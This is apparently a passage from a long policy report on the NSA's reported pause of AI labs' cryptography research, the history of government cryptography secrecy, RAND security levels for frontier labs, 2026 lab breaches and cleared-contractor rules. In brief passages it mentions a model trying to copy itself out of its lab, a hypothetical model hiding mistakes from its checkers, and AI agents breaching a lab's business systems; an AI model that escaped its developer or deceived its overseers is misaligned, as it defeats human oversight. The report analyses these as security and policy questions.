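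On December 6, Reuters cited sources who said that all three labs had paused at the NSA's request (reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The *New York Times* had already reported the same about OpenAI and Anthropic. But VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied.

Wheatley contradicts himself on the timing. He writes that Anthropic stopped in October and the other two labs in November, but also that the order to halt came just before the December 2 warning. The labs may have stopped in response to an earlier, informal request. He also calls it an "order," which implies more government power than the "request" in the Reuters story, and no public document shows which word is right.

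The pause may not have been complete. The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. They could have stopped trying to develop attacks while still measuring what new models can do.

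Classification limits who may learn a result, but cleared scientists can keep working on the problem. If the reports are right, the NSA instead asked the labs to pause the search for new results, at least outside the small team.

### The NSA's proposals

Reuters reported that the NSA is considering three restrictions. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would see significant code-breaking results first. Companies would have to limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

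Anthropic and OpenAI have started on the last of these proposals by strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models. The other two would give the government more power. A first look would let the NSA study an attack before the lab told other companies, and a clearance rule would let officials decide which of the lab's researchers could do the work.

The NSA has shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography. Geller (2026) reported on December 7, in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that major companies and independent experts opposed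 research controls, saying the controls would harm national security.

The clearance proposal also has a legal problem, because officials generally can't classify research that a lab funds itself. The NSA could avoid this by paying a lab to continue the work. Otherwise, the government would probably need export controls or a new law.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that it was right for the government to have a large role in deciding how encryption work proceeds and "who sees what when". OpenAI had objected in June to making government limits on model releases the long-term default, but Altman treated encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

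### The government's reasons

According to VandeHei, one worry among some intelligence officials is theft: China might take what the labs have found and use it against encrypted systems. A pause reduces that risk by leaving less to steal. It also gives companies time to replace vulnerable systems before anyone finds a more practical attack. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions, so its reasons for the proposed rules are known mostly from other people's accounts.

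Replacing cryptography takes a long time. The NSA warned in its December 2 release that some devices use algorithms that are difficult to update, so owners might have to replace the hardware. It added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

This second danger makes it hard to say when the secrecy should end, because better encryption can't protect messages that a spy has already copied. If a spy copied an encrypted message in 2024 and its contents stay sensitive for 25 years, a new attack could do damage until 2049, even if the sender switches to better encryption in 2027. Officials could therefore argue for secrecy long after the labs finish upgrading their systems.

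### Objections to the restrictions

A clearance rule would most affect the labs' many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work if officials classified it. A lab would have to seek exemptions for them or reassign the research to Americans, but either way the foreign researchers would still know what they had already discovered.

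Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement gives his argument some support, because two labs found weaknesses separately. They may not have found the same weakness, but the discoveries evidently did not depend on one company's secret method.

Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is about two-thirds of that lead, but the estimates are of the models' overall ability, which Anthropic kept improving while its cryptography research was paused. The loss in cryptography could be larger or smaller, depending on whether Chinese labs are working on the same problems.

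The case for a pause is therefore stronger if theft is the main danger than if rivals are likely to make the discoveries themselves. Stopping work at an American lab leaves a thief with less to take, but it doesn't slow a Chinese lab running its own model. It also delays the discovery of weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, made a similar argument in Fortune on December 4 (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She wrote that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger. She favored careful disclosure but argued against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. A lab could follow her advice by keeping a dangerous attack secret until people had replaced the vulnerable algorithm, as long as it kept looking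 for other attacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced new restrictions and cited Goldwasser's argument in the same statement. If the news reports are right, the companies had already paused the kind of research she was defending. They may have been signaling disagreement with the NSA while doing what it asked.

Critics also distrust the NSA because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge, Wheatley reported. A new attack helps the NSA break into foreign communications only while its targets keep using the weak algorithm, so an agency that saw every important result first could be tempted to delay the fix.

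Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, an earlier warning could have avoided the current rush. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics itself. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new is some evidence that the NSA did not know, but the agency might not have told even a close ally about its best code-breaking methods.

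Giving a civilian agency the first look would reduce this conflict of interest, but VandeHei writes that only the NSA has the staff and technical skill to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Another agency could still help decide when to warn the public, since that decision depends on the harm to banks, hospitals and other users as well as on mathematics.

### Earlier attempts to keep cryptography secret

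The NSA has often tried to restrict other people's cryptography. An early case involved differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack many ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the technique secret. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and the IBM designer Don Coppersmith confirmed IBM's earlier discovery in 1994.

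IBM's silence is the closest precedent for the 2026 findings, because a private company found an attack and withheld it after talking to the NSA. The secret lasted about 16 years, but a similar one is unlikely to last that long if several labs' models can find the same attack within months.

The NSA played conflicting roles in the same cipher's design. It helped make DES resistant to an attack that few people knew about, but also pressed for a shorter key. IBM had proposed 64 bits, and the final standard used 56, which made guessing the key 256 times easier. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, on his cr.yp.to blog (2022), describes the NSA's policy toward public standards as sabotage.

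Academics began to resist in 1977. In July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society of engineers that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could violate arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had helped found modern public cryptography with Whitfield Diffie, presented the disputed research at a conference that October, and nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two private inventors' patent applications for encryption devices, but after protests it withdrew both orders within the year.

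The NSA then tried persuasion. At its request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for a paper to be changed or withheld, but researchers would still be free to publish it. George Davida, one of the inventors who had received a secrecy order, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the scheme lost importance as the field grew.

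An incident in 1989 showed how fragile the voluntary system was. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the next year.

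Universities won a broader promise in 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires controls on federally funded fundamental research, the government must impose them through classification, unless a statute provides otherwise. The directive was meant to stop officials from restricting university science through vague, informal rules. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

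NSDD-189 offers the labs little protection. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research. The labs paid for their cryptography work themselves and often keep their methods secret. Still, the directive's preference for formal classification over informal restrictions is relevant to a pause that no official has publicly announced.

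In the 1990s, the government fought over encryption software as well as research. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them. Companies and the public rejected it. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for possible export violations after his encryption program spread abroad, and closed the case without charges in 1996. Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of its export restrictions in January 2000, before the court could decide again.

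| Attempt | How it ended |
|---|---|
| IBM's secrecy about differential cryptanalysis, from 1974 | Academics published the technique in 1990 |
| Warning about conference papers, 1977 | Hellman presented the research without prosecution |
| Secrecy orders on two inventions, 1978 | The government withdrew them |
| Voluntary review, from 1981 | It faded as the field grew |
| Export controls, 1990s | The government relaxed most of them in 2000 |

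The record favors Soghoian's prediction that the restrictions will fail, but conditions have changed. In 1977 the NSA faced academics who wanted to publish, worked at many universities and needed little more than pencil and paper. In 2026 it could reach much of the leading American AI research by contacting three companies. Those companies already keep many secrets, and one of them had lost the use of two models in June because of a government order. They have more reason than a university to accept an informal request. But such requests don't restrain foreign labs or academics whose models become good enough to make the same discoveries.

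### Score on the eight comparison features

The table rates how closely the episode resembles classification. The last column assumes that the NSA's proposals become binding.

| Feature | Arrangement in early December 2026 | Resemblance now | Resemblance under the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret | The labs, after consulting officials | Partial | Partial, or strong if the NSA can forbid disclosure |
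| What the secrecy covers, and its grades | A national security subject, with no announced grades | Partial | Partial, because "sensitive" work has no public definition |
| Who gets access | Selected staff, officials and briefed outsiders | Partial | Strong |
| Who vets people | Mostly their employers | Weak | Strong |
| How holders handle the material | By the labs' own rules, as far as outsiders know | Weak | Unknown |
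| What sanctions follow | Loss of further briefings, and ordinary employment or contract penalties | Weak | Unknown |
| How long secrecy lasts | No announced end date | Weak | Weak, unless officials add a date |
| Who outside can inspect | The NSA sees findings, but no independent body is known to review the secrecy | Weak | Weak, unless officials add independent review |

Under the proposals, the labs' cryptography research would resemble classified work most closely in who may do it, but would have none of classification's limits on how long officials can keep it secret. Formal classification would at least set release dates and give researchers a right to appeal. An informal request does neither, although it may let foreign researchers keep reading their own work.

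## What would government-grade security require, and is it worth the cost?

Stopping a foreign intelligence service that made a lab its top target would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Anthropic says no frontier lab can provide that level of security yet. Whether labs should try depends largely on how much of their rivals' progress comes from theft, which is hard to measure.

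### Five levels of attacker and defense

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, in a 2024 RAND report. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, with levels ISL1 to ISL5. Each level is a set of defenses meant to stop an operation of a certain size.

| Level | Attacker | Rough limit on one operation | Examples of defenses added for insights |
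|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted disks, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal gang, corporate spy or disloyal insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Codewords, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behavior |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Shielded rooms, isolated networks, strict travel rules |
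| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

A disloyal insider has much less money than a criminal gang but far better access. RAND puts them at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment.

The most capable states can each run more than 100 level-4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. A lab therefore needs SL5 only if its secrets are among the few things such a state wants most. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most level-5 operations.

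At ISL3, a lab gives secret projects codewords and their own confidentiality agreements, bans USB drives, and spot-checks whether employees follow the rules. Researchers would notice these measures, but most of the restrictions apply only at work.

Under ISL4, employees would have to report certain relationships and follow rules on social media and foreign travel. They could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The lab would require vacations, partly because a stand-in might notice something odd. It might also plant false information to trace leaks. Its buildings would need soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, and its secure areas could not have wireless internet. Researchers could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, though they could presumably use the lab's own models.

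At ISL5, all work on the most sensitive insights would take place in approved secure locations, on networks with no outside connection. Staff would need a clearance or an equivalent check. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, which would be difficult for AI researchers because they often combine ideas from several areas. The lab would buy equipment for different compartments through separate channels, so that one compromised supplier could not expose everything. It would make no exceptions, even during an outage. Building and accrediting the secure facilities can take years.

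### How RAND set the levels

The 2026 levels are based on the judgment of 20 experts. Ten attended a RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. The experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defenses could reduce the danger. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and looked for gaps between the strength of the attackers and the defenses. For example, if an attack scored 4 and the defenses only 2, the level was probably too weak.

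The researchers then asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum for corrections. This process can reveal missing defenses, but it can't show that a lab built to ISL4 would keep out a state.

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the danger from insiders and human spies, but they disagreed about physical security. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential. The intelligence veterans may know more about how states spy, or may just be used to working in such buildings.

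The experts also disagreed about measures that slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was expensive and that the threat was real, but they differed over whether a particular lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. The RAND team deliberately left that question open.

### Where the labs stand

Estimates of the labs' current security level conflict, partly because they come from different years. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. By spring 2026, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier labs at roughly SL3, without rating them separately.

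In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic repeated that its ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states, and added that no other frontier developer could stop them either, according to ai.rud.is. RAND's level 3 (SL3) explicitly covers insiders as senior as a member of the research leadership, so Anthropic's stated goal falls short of SL3 on insiders.

In other respects Anthropic goes beyond SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's rule allowing only approved software is an SL4 measure. Its limits on outgoing data come close to another SL4 measure, but Anthropic enforces them through its network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement. A single SL rating therefore describes a lab's security poorly, especially since an attacker will look for the weakest part.

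That weakest part may be one of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage also covers spies inside those companies, and that its defenses probably don't cover them.

Anthropic has published the most detailed plans for improvement. In February 2026 it proposed a small "mock secure research environment" to find out how extreme security would affect its work. It later moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to free up resources for more immediate improvements. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes, mostly leaving physical security aside, and tested how much they reduced productivity, but it gave no figures. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", although it had expressed doubts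 about isolated networks in May.

Anthropic's main deadline for hardening its systems is July 1, 2027. But the company thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams, including in weapons development, as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, its models could become much more valuable to a foreign state months before it finishes the hardening.

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but has not promised to reach it alone. OpenAI's policy requires extra security for any model that reaches its "Critical" danger level, even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found that the details of such measures were vague or missing.

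### The breaches of 2026

Anthropic's known security failures in 2026 came through mistakes and outside companies rather than attacks on its weight storage. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic had planned. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.

The contractors who got into Mythos Preview in April used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. This route was open for about two weeks according to ai.rud.is, or several weeks according to The Next Web. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed the contractors.

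*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the same model on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. This may be the same incident or a second one.

In October, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which summarizes a *Washington Post* report.

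Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had exaggerated what it meant for national security. Anthropic also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

Neither the April contractors nor Cathedral took any weights, which is some evidence that Anthropic's strictest controls work. But insights could still leak through meeting transcripts and internal messages, where researchers might describe a new training method. Anthropic said the exposed information concerned only computer systems, sales and personnel. If so, keeping business records apart from research prevented a more serious loss.

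The Cathedral intrusion also shows a problem with RAND's scale, which measures attackers by their people and money. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that AI had closed the gap in labor and tools that used to separate state-backed operations from individual hackers. One person with good AI agents might now do work that once took ten people. A lab that met RAND's 2024 description of SL3 could therefore be easier to break into today, even if its defenses haven't changed.

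### The case for a lockdown

The best-known case for much stronger security is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that advanced AI will decide military competition between states, so China and other rivals will try to steal it. He wrote that companies can't stop them alone, so the government has to help.

The security he proposed resembles SL5. Data centers, including those that run models for customers, would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would have clearances, work in rooms built for classified information, and accept constant monitoring. The NSA or a similar agency would keep testing the defenses.

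He wanted labs to protect algorithmic insights first. A stolen GPT-4 would soon be obsolete, but researchers were already developing the methods behind later systems. He thought that by the time AI matched human researchers, these methods could help China as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He also believed labs could protect them, because only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough.

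### Is a lead in AI decisive?

Since 2024, models have found software flaws and cryptographic weaknesses, which leaves little doubt that AI matters to national security. It is less certain that a slight lead in AI would give a country a decisive military advantage, because the country would still have to turn its models into weapons, plans or intelligence before its rivals caught up.

Whether government-grade security is worth the cost also depends on how fast AI progresses. Aschenbrenner expected AI to start improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The recent mathematical discoveries are evidence for the faster scenarios, but they do not show how much a short lead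 would matter in a war.

Open-weight models are a bigger challenge to the argument. Aschenbrenner expected the leading American labs to pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked. If the 90-day estimate of China's lag is right, they have not, because several leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If spies could download an equally good model three months later, stealing an American lab's public model would gain them only three months.

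However, the labs have unreleased models that are reportedly far stronger. A state that stole one could gain much more than the gap between public models suggests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore proposes starting with the riskiest internal models and protecting them to at least SL4. This would cost less than securing every model, and internal models are easier to isolate because they don't have to serve customers over the internet.

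### Are states stealing it?

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. There is good evidence of attempts to get the labs' secrets, including Linwei Ding's thefts from Google and applicants to Anthropic who used false identities. The success of Chinese labs also fits his prediction, but theft is only one possible explanation for it.

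Another is distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic again accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success with comparatively little computing power partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models.

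A shielded building does not stop distillation or independent discovery. But as labs get better at blocking distillation and verifying customers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, a risk Anthropic raised in its August report.

The lack of a confirmed theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent spy would try to hide the theft.

### Can companies defend themselves?

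The claim that companies need help against states is the best supported part of the argument. Anthropic's admission and the RAND team's doubts that a lab could reach ISL4 or ISL5 alone both support it. Gekker and colleagues concluded that the threat from states exceeds what any one company can handle. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to labs and governments and could profit from their recommendations, but RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

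As a partial counterexample, Aschenbrenner himself mentioned that some trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. Labs could learn from those firms, but not much about resisting an intelligence agency, since the firms mostly have to worry about competitors.

Government officials have powers and knowledge that companies lack, but moving a secret onto a government network does not guarantee its safety. Aschenbrenner's list of successful spying includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

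Even if labs need government help, the government could warn them about specific spies, test their defenses or pay for secure buildings without deciding who may work at the labs or what they may publish.

### Slower research

Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow the labs, but he argued that it was better for American research to run at 90 percent speed and stay secret than at full speed and have everything stolen. A single lab might refuse to slow down by 10 percent if its competitors did not, so he wanted all of them to accept the same burden.

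His comparison assumes that without a lockdown, rivals would get everything immediately. If they get only part of their progress from theft, the effect on the lead is roughly:

change in lead over a year, in months = 12 × (rival's slowdown − lab's slowdown)

Both slowdowns are fractions of normal speed, and the formula assumes that the two sides would otherwise advance equally fast.

| How much the lockdown slows the rival | Lab slowed by 10% | Lab slowed by 30% |
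|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lead shrinks by 0.6 months | Lead shrinks by 3 months |
| 30% | Lead grows by 2.4 months | No change |
| 60% | Lead grows by 6 months | Lead grows by 3.6 months |

Suppose, for illustration, that a lockdown slowed the lab by 30 percent and its rival by 5 percent. A lead of about three months would then be gone in a year. The same lockdown would be well worth it if the rival depended heavily on stolen research. Anthropic's unpublished productivity tests could help estimate how much the lab would slow down. Intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate the effect on the rival.

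A lockdown could also be worthwhile if the lead shrank, because it might keep a dangerous model from terrorists or a reckless government. The formula doesn't include this benefit, which is smaller if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available.

Aschenbrenner also argued that delay would make the disruption worse, because the government would eventually demand a sudden crackdown. That is a good reason to plan secure buildings early, since they take years to complete. It is a weaker reason to restrict researchers' travel and conversations now, because a lab can introduce those rules much faster.

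### Safety work, oversight and power

Security can help make AI safer. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's monitoring and filters. Preventing theft might also give the lab a larger lead over competitors, and so more time for safety tests. Isolation could help contain a model that tried to copy itself out of the company.

But safety researchers also learn from one another. Suppose a team discovers that its model hides mistakes from the people checking it. Other labs would need to know, but at ISL4 the team's paper would have to pass a review, and at ISL5 the team could discuss sensitive details only in approved places. A lab could exempt safety findings, though some of those findings also reveal how the model works.

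Under government-grade security, fewer outsiders would understand the most capable systems. If evaluators needed clearances, many foreign experts could not take part, and the remaining evaluators might face tighter limits on publishing than METR did. Embedding evaluators inside a lab would partly solve this problem. Anthropic has committed to doing so and planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators' access and independence.

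Security can limit power or concentrate it, depending on what it restricts. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights limits what a chief executive or a spy can do alone. Keeping a model's existence secret gives more power to the few people who know about it, because they can use it without outsiders noticing.

### What the government could require

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US programs that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that successful programs need capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and had more security gaps.

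The researchers proposed three programs for AI and compared them with voluntary cooperation. The ratings are their own judgments.

| Approach | Main means of enforcement | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | Penalties and orders to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium | Medium |
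| Certification by an industry body | Loss of certification and public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government cooperation | None | Low | Low | Low |

Mandatory standards would probably protect labs best against foreign states. Inspectors could visit a lab, and government hackers could test its defenses. But Congress would have to pass a law, and strict rules could shut out smaller companies that can't afford to comply. Mitch and colleagues propose matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources.

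The government could require stronger security through contracts without a new law, but the requirements would apply only to companies that want federal business. They might also protect only part of a lab. Anthropic already runs a separate version of Claude for national security work, so it could meet strict conditions for that version without changing how most of its researchers work.

An industry body would know more about the technology than a new regulator, but it would depend on members who could leave if the rules became too demanding. Voluntary cooperation could begin soonest and could include intelligence warnings, help with vetting and government tests of a lab's defenses. It works best for problems a lab already wants to solve. A lab that fears losing customers to a faster competitor may still put off constructing an expensive secure building.

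Belfield suggested introducing regulation gradually. Companies would first tell the government how they protected their weights, and the requirements would become stricter as AI grew more dangerous. Governments could deny advanced chips to labs that refused. His proposal built on the Biden administration's reporting rules, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

The main federal measures of 2026 deal more with who may use a model than with how well a lab guards it. Neither Trump's June memo to security agencies nor the House bill on remote access would require labs to meet SL4.

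Anthropic (2026) classed the theft of a major model's weights as a "critical safety incident" in its proposal to policymakers. Requiring labs to report such incidents would help officials respond and might warn other labs, but only after the thief had the weights. Labs also can't report a theft they never noticed, so government testing of their defenses would be a useful addition.

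## Could a frontier lab be run like a cleared defence contractor?

A frontier lab can already run part of its business like a cleared defence contractor. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and several of its competitors have agreed to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. But the rules for these contractors protect the government's information, and most of what a lab wants to hide is its own. To put a whole lab under those rules, the government would have to pay for the lab's research, take control of it or get a new law from Congress.

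### How a company gets a facility clearance

The main rules for contractors are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part of the Code of Federal Regulations. For companies that work for the Pentagon, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides whether to grant the clearance and inspects the company afterward.

The process starts when a government agency or cleared contractor sponsors the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it can do so as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified information. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct.

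The company then names a security officer, an official in charge of insider threats and a senior manager accountable for the facility. One person can hold more than one of these posts, but each holder needs a personal clearance at the company's level. The company must also list anyone else who can influence its management or its classified work, including majority shareholders. DCSA can require those people to get clearances too, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information, so a company with a Top Secret clearance can have directors who are not allowed to read its classified files.

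DCSA also looks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* says this exists when a foreign interest has enough power over a company to gain unauthorized access to secrets or to harm its classified work. A foreign investor doesn't automatically disqualify a company, and the remedy depends on how much power the investor has.

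| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the investor and certifies every year that it has no access to secrets |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
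| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to the most sensitive secrets usually needs a separate government finding |
| Control of the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the investor's votes, and the investor keeps the financial benefit |

According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the difference between the last two arrangements is that a voting trust also transfers legal title in the company to the trustees. Foreign influence can come from debts and customers as well as shares, so DCSA may ask a company to change a loan agreement or earn less of its income abroad.

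A defence contractor's insider-threat program must collect signs that an employee may be a danger and report them to the government. The company must pass on damaging information about a cleared employee even if that employee has left, and must report suspected espionage to the FBI. The rules forbid reports based on rumor.

A company with a facility clearance needs separate DCSA approval of its safes, vaults or secure rooms before it can keep classified material on its premises. Officials must also authorize any computer that processes classified information. At the end of each day, the company checks that staff have locked everything away, and it may search people as they leave.

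DCSA inspects contractors regularly and can arrive unannounced. Inspectors may examine employees and every area under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify the result. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, DCSA can revoke its clearance, and it must then return or dispose of the material.

### Who owns a cleared company's inventions

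None of this makes the company's own inventions secret. Suppose an engineer at a cleared lab uses the lab's money to develop a better training method. Under the contractor rules, an agency can classify the method only if it passes the usual ownership test and incorporates classified information the lab had already received. A method developed from published papers with private money meets neither condition, so the lab may publish it, though nuclear information remains the exception.

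These conditions give a lab a strong reason to separate its classified work from its other work. If an engineer learned a secret technique on a military project and used it in the lab's commercial training code, the government could claim the right to classify part of that code. Keeping the two projects separate protects both the government's secrets and the lab's freedom to sell its products.

### The Pentagon's contracts with the labs

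The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements, each worth up to $200 million, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of tools that the military now uses on its classified networks.

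All four agreements include a two-way exchange of information. The labs were also to forecast the risks of their next models and features so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", according to a passage of the contracts reproduced by the AI Now Institute. The contracts therefore let the Pentagon learn about dangers that a lab hasn't disclosed to the public, without classifying anything the lab owns.

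The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a custom version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". Officials could classify that version but not the ordinary one.

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. DW listed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight. Both noted that the Pentagon had left out Anthropic, whose Claude had until recently been one of the few models approved for those networks.

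### How a commercial model handles secret documents

A lab doesn't need its own secure facility to supply a model for classified work. Claude reached the military's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and servers, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

Secure systems usually keep the documents separate from the model. German gives the example of an intelligence analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of documents that she is allowed to see and passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on a secure server. The model uses them to write an answer, and the system often deletes the exchange when she finishes. If she works only on Iraq, her library contains no secret files on China, so the model can't reveal any to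 her.

Training a model on those documents would be riskier, because the model might repeat them to a user who isn't allowed to see them. The trained weights would probably meet both conditions for classification, so the lab couldn't sell that version to the public. Having the model look up the documents instead avoids this problem, because its weights don't change.

Secrecy also prevents the lab from seeing how the government uses its model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a safeguard in Claude Gov that gives each request a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block requests. The company's limits on military use are contractual promises that it has no technical way to enforce. On its public service, by contrast, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and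 sometimes step in.

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos, according to a June 2026 Small Wars Journal summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and it is unconfirmed whether the NSA used the model for offensive hacking.

Sending staff to an agency is a normal part of contracting. Contractors working on a government site follow the host agency's security rules, so the NSA can control what these engineers see and take off site without inspecting Anthropic's offices. The engineers might still return with a better sense of what the NSA finds useful, and information barriers inside the company can't remove that knowledge.

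### The dispute over Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

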